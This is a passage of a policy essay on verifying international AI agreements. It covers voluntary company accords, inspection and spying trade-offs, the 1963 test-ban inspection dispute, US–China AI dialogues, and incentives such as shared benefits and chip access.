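Companies have also supported some binding rules. Anthropic drafted the federal bill that relies on outside evaluators, and OpenAI called in September for mandatory national safety rules. Both could accept such laws fairly easily, since they already publish safety frameworks and evaluate their models.

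The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker still. President Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes provisions for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In the first game, auditors may raise *p*, but the legal penalty is zero, so *pF* is zero too. The only remaining penalty is bad publicity, which might not deter a company that expected to win the race.

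The companies have accepted people who watch, report and advise, but they still decide whether to run their AI systems, so none of this amounts to consent to a proof mandate. They would have more reason to accept proofs for the software around a model. A verified sandbox or access-control program also protects a company's secrets from thieves, so the company would benefit even if no rival complied.

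### Why states fear inspection

States have an extra reason to refuse, because inspectors may also spy on them. Arms-control scholars call this the *transparency–security trade-off*. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes it as a feature of every agreement with monitoring. Each side needs enough access to judge whether the other is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war.

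How much verification reveals beyond compliance depends on the technology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on other scholars' comparison between missiles and biological weapons. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use, so states can count silos by satellite without learning much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, so an inspector has to enter the plant to find out which, and may see valuable commercial processes there.

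AI data centres fall between these cases. They are large and use a lot of power, but one cluster of chips may serve customers, scientists and spies. Daley points out that inspectors who checked the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites support national security.

Zero-knowledge proofs make the trade-off between verification and secrecy much less severe, but they don't remove it, because a rival can still learn from when the proofs arrive and how many there are. They might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if the rival combines them with satellite images, electricity records and job advertisements. The host also has to worry about what a more capable AI could infer from the same records in five years.

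Daley expects these problems to make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more inspections, and more inspections increase the fear of spying. His main remedy is *filterability*, which means the host can check for itself what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

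Even unlimited access to declared sites would leave the question of secret ones. No proof can rule those out, so a rival can only search, and become more confident each time it finds nothing. Suppose the rival begins with a 20 per cent suspicion that a secret site exists, and a thorough search would find such a site 70 per cent of the time. After one search finds nothing, its suspicion falls to 7 per cent:

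> (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 0.07

After a second independent search finds nothing, suspicion falls to about 2 per cent. It never reaches zero, so governments have to decide how much they can accept.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this decision in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could detect explosions in the atmosphere, but an underground test could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Americans asked for seven. Soviet officials suspected that the inspectors would spy.

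The four extra inspections might have deterred cheating. Suppose 50 suspicious tremors occur in a year, five of them are secret tests, and an inspection always identifies a test. Inspectors who choose three tremors at random have a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one test. With seven inspections, their chance is 55 per cent. If the payoffs are those of the first game and the penalty is 2, inspectors need a 50 per cent chance to deter cheating, so seven inspections would be enough and three would not.

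But different assumptions would give a different answer. If the penalty were 4, three inspections would be enough. If the Soviet Union planned only one secret test, seven inspections would have a 14 per cent chance of finding it. Each government's number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, and Daley stresses that neither came from a technical expert.

Opponents of the ban could also make the uncertainty look larger by assuming that tests were easy to hide. Setting off an underground explosion in a big enough cavity makes the tremor much weaker, but a state would have needed suitable geology, a great deal of secret digging and a way to contain other traces. Supporters could emphasise these difficulties, but science didn't settle which risks were tolerable.

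The two governments never agreed on a number, and they disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. The ban they signed later that year therefore left out underground tests, which both countries continued for decades.

Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same kind of argument over how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly. Proofs would help with declared runs, just as better seismographs helped to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, but each government would still have to decide how much doubt to accept about undeclared ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) warns that verification problems might make AI agreements infeasible even if states agreed on the rules.

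Shared research can reduce disagreement before negotiations begin. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In Venice in September 2024, Chinese and Western researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) called for similar work on AI, to develop methods that would let states verify safety claims made by developers, and potentially by other states. Governments could fund this research without accepting any limit on their own AI. Daley thinks it would have to proceed in short cycles, because AI is advancing too quickly for a two-decade effort.

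### The United States and China

The two governments took a first step in late September 2026, when Trump hosted Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington. They agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The Americans call the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese call them the "AI Dialogue", but the commitments are nearly identical. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November.

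An incident channel doesn't involve inspections. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites an analyst who says each government would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He argued that the United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

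Trump said that weekend that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A few days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Trump's tone changed after he met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency said Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always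 Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

On 20 November Trump went further and said he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he explained. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

This is a real change for a president who had said regulation would help China win the race. But neither government has announced a way to verify any of it. The military promise would be especially hard to check, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer thought about a decision or simply clicked "approve" on an AI's plan. Meanwhile, the race continues. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented in other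 countries. Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

### What would make acceptance more likely

A *shared warning* could change how both sides see the payoffs. If an accident convinced them that racing might ruin the winner, they would move from the first game to the second, where trust can be enough. Both have to believe the warning, because either side could restart the race if it doubted it. The Hugging Face attack was public and led companies to pause, but an accident inside a secret Chinese or American laboratory might frighten only one government. The incident channel could therefore help a future agreement more than its modest terms suggest, if each side reports its own accidents honestly.

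Joint compliance is more attractive when it places little burden on each side. Daley considers an agreement under which each side would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, with no limit on their size. Both could keep developing AI, and neither would have to fear a surprise from the other. The agreement would also give inspectors practice and test the proof systems before anyone relied on either to enforce a cap. But Daley warns that a state expecting to win a lasting advantage would have no reason to give its rival advance notice.

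States are unlikely to accept inspections that their rival refuses, but the main difficulty with *symmetric duties* is that identical rules can have unequal effects. Ten inspections a year in each country would cover a much smaller share of the computing in a country with five times as many chips. A cap on training would favour whichever side had better algorithms. Negotiators would have to argue about shares and outcomes as well as the number of inspections, and the leading country would still ask what it gained by letting the other keep up.

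*Access to benefits* could be part of the answer. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that gave up nuclear weapons were promised help with civilian nuclear technology. Shulman and Armstrong similarly suggest that an AI agreement could share the benefits among all powers. Suppose each member receives AI services worth *b*, and loses them if inspectors catch it cheating. The condition for compliance becomes

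> *p*(*F* + *b*) ≥ 1.

With a penalty of 1 and benefits of 1, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. Losing a benefit deters cheating as effectively as a penalty of the same size. Withdrawing a benefit may also be easier than imposing a penalty, because the other members only have to stop providing it.

Denying advanced chips to states that refuse to join would give them a reason to reconsider only if joining would restore their access. The United States already restricts China's access for other reasons, and Trump has said that he would accept selling China none. According to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they may still buy, as they try to develop their own. The longer this continues, the less China has to lose by staying out. To use chips to bring China into an agreement, the United States would have to offer to sell it some.
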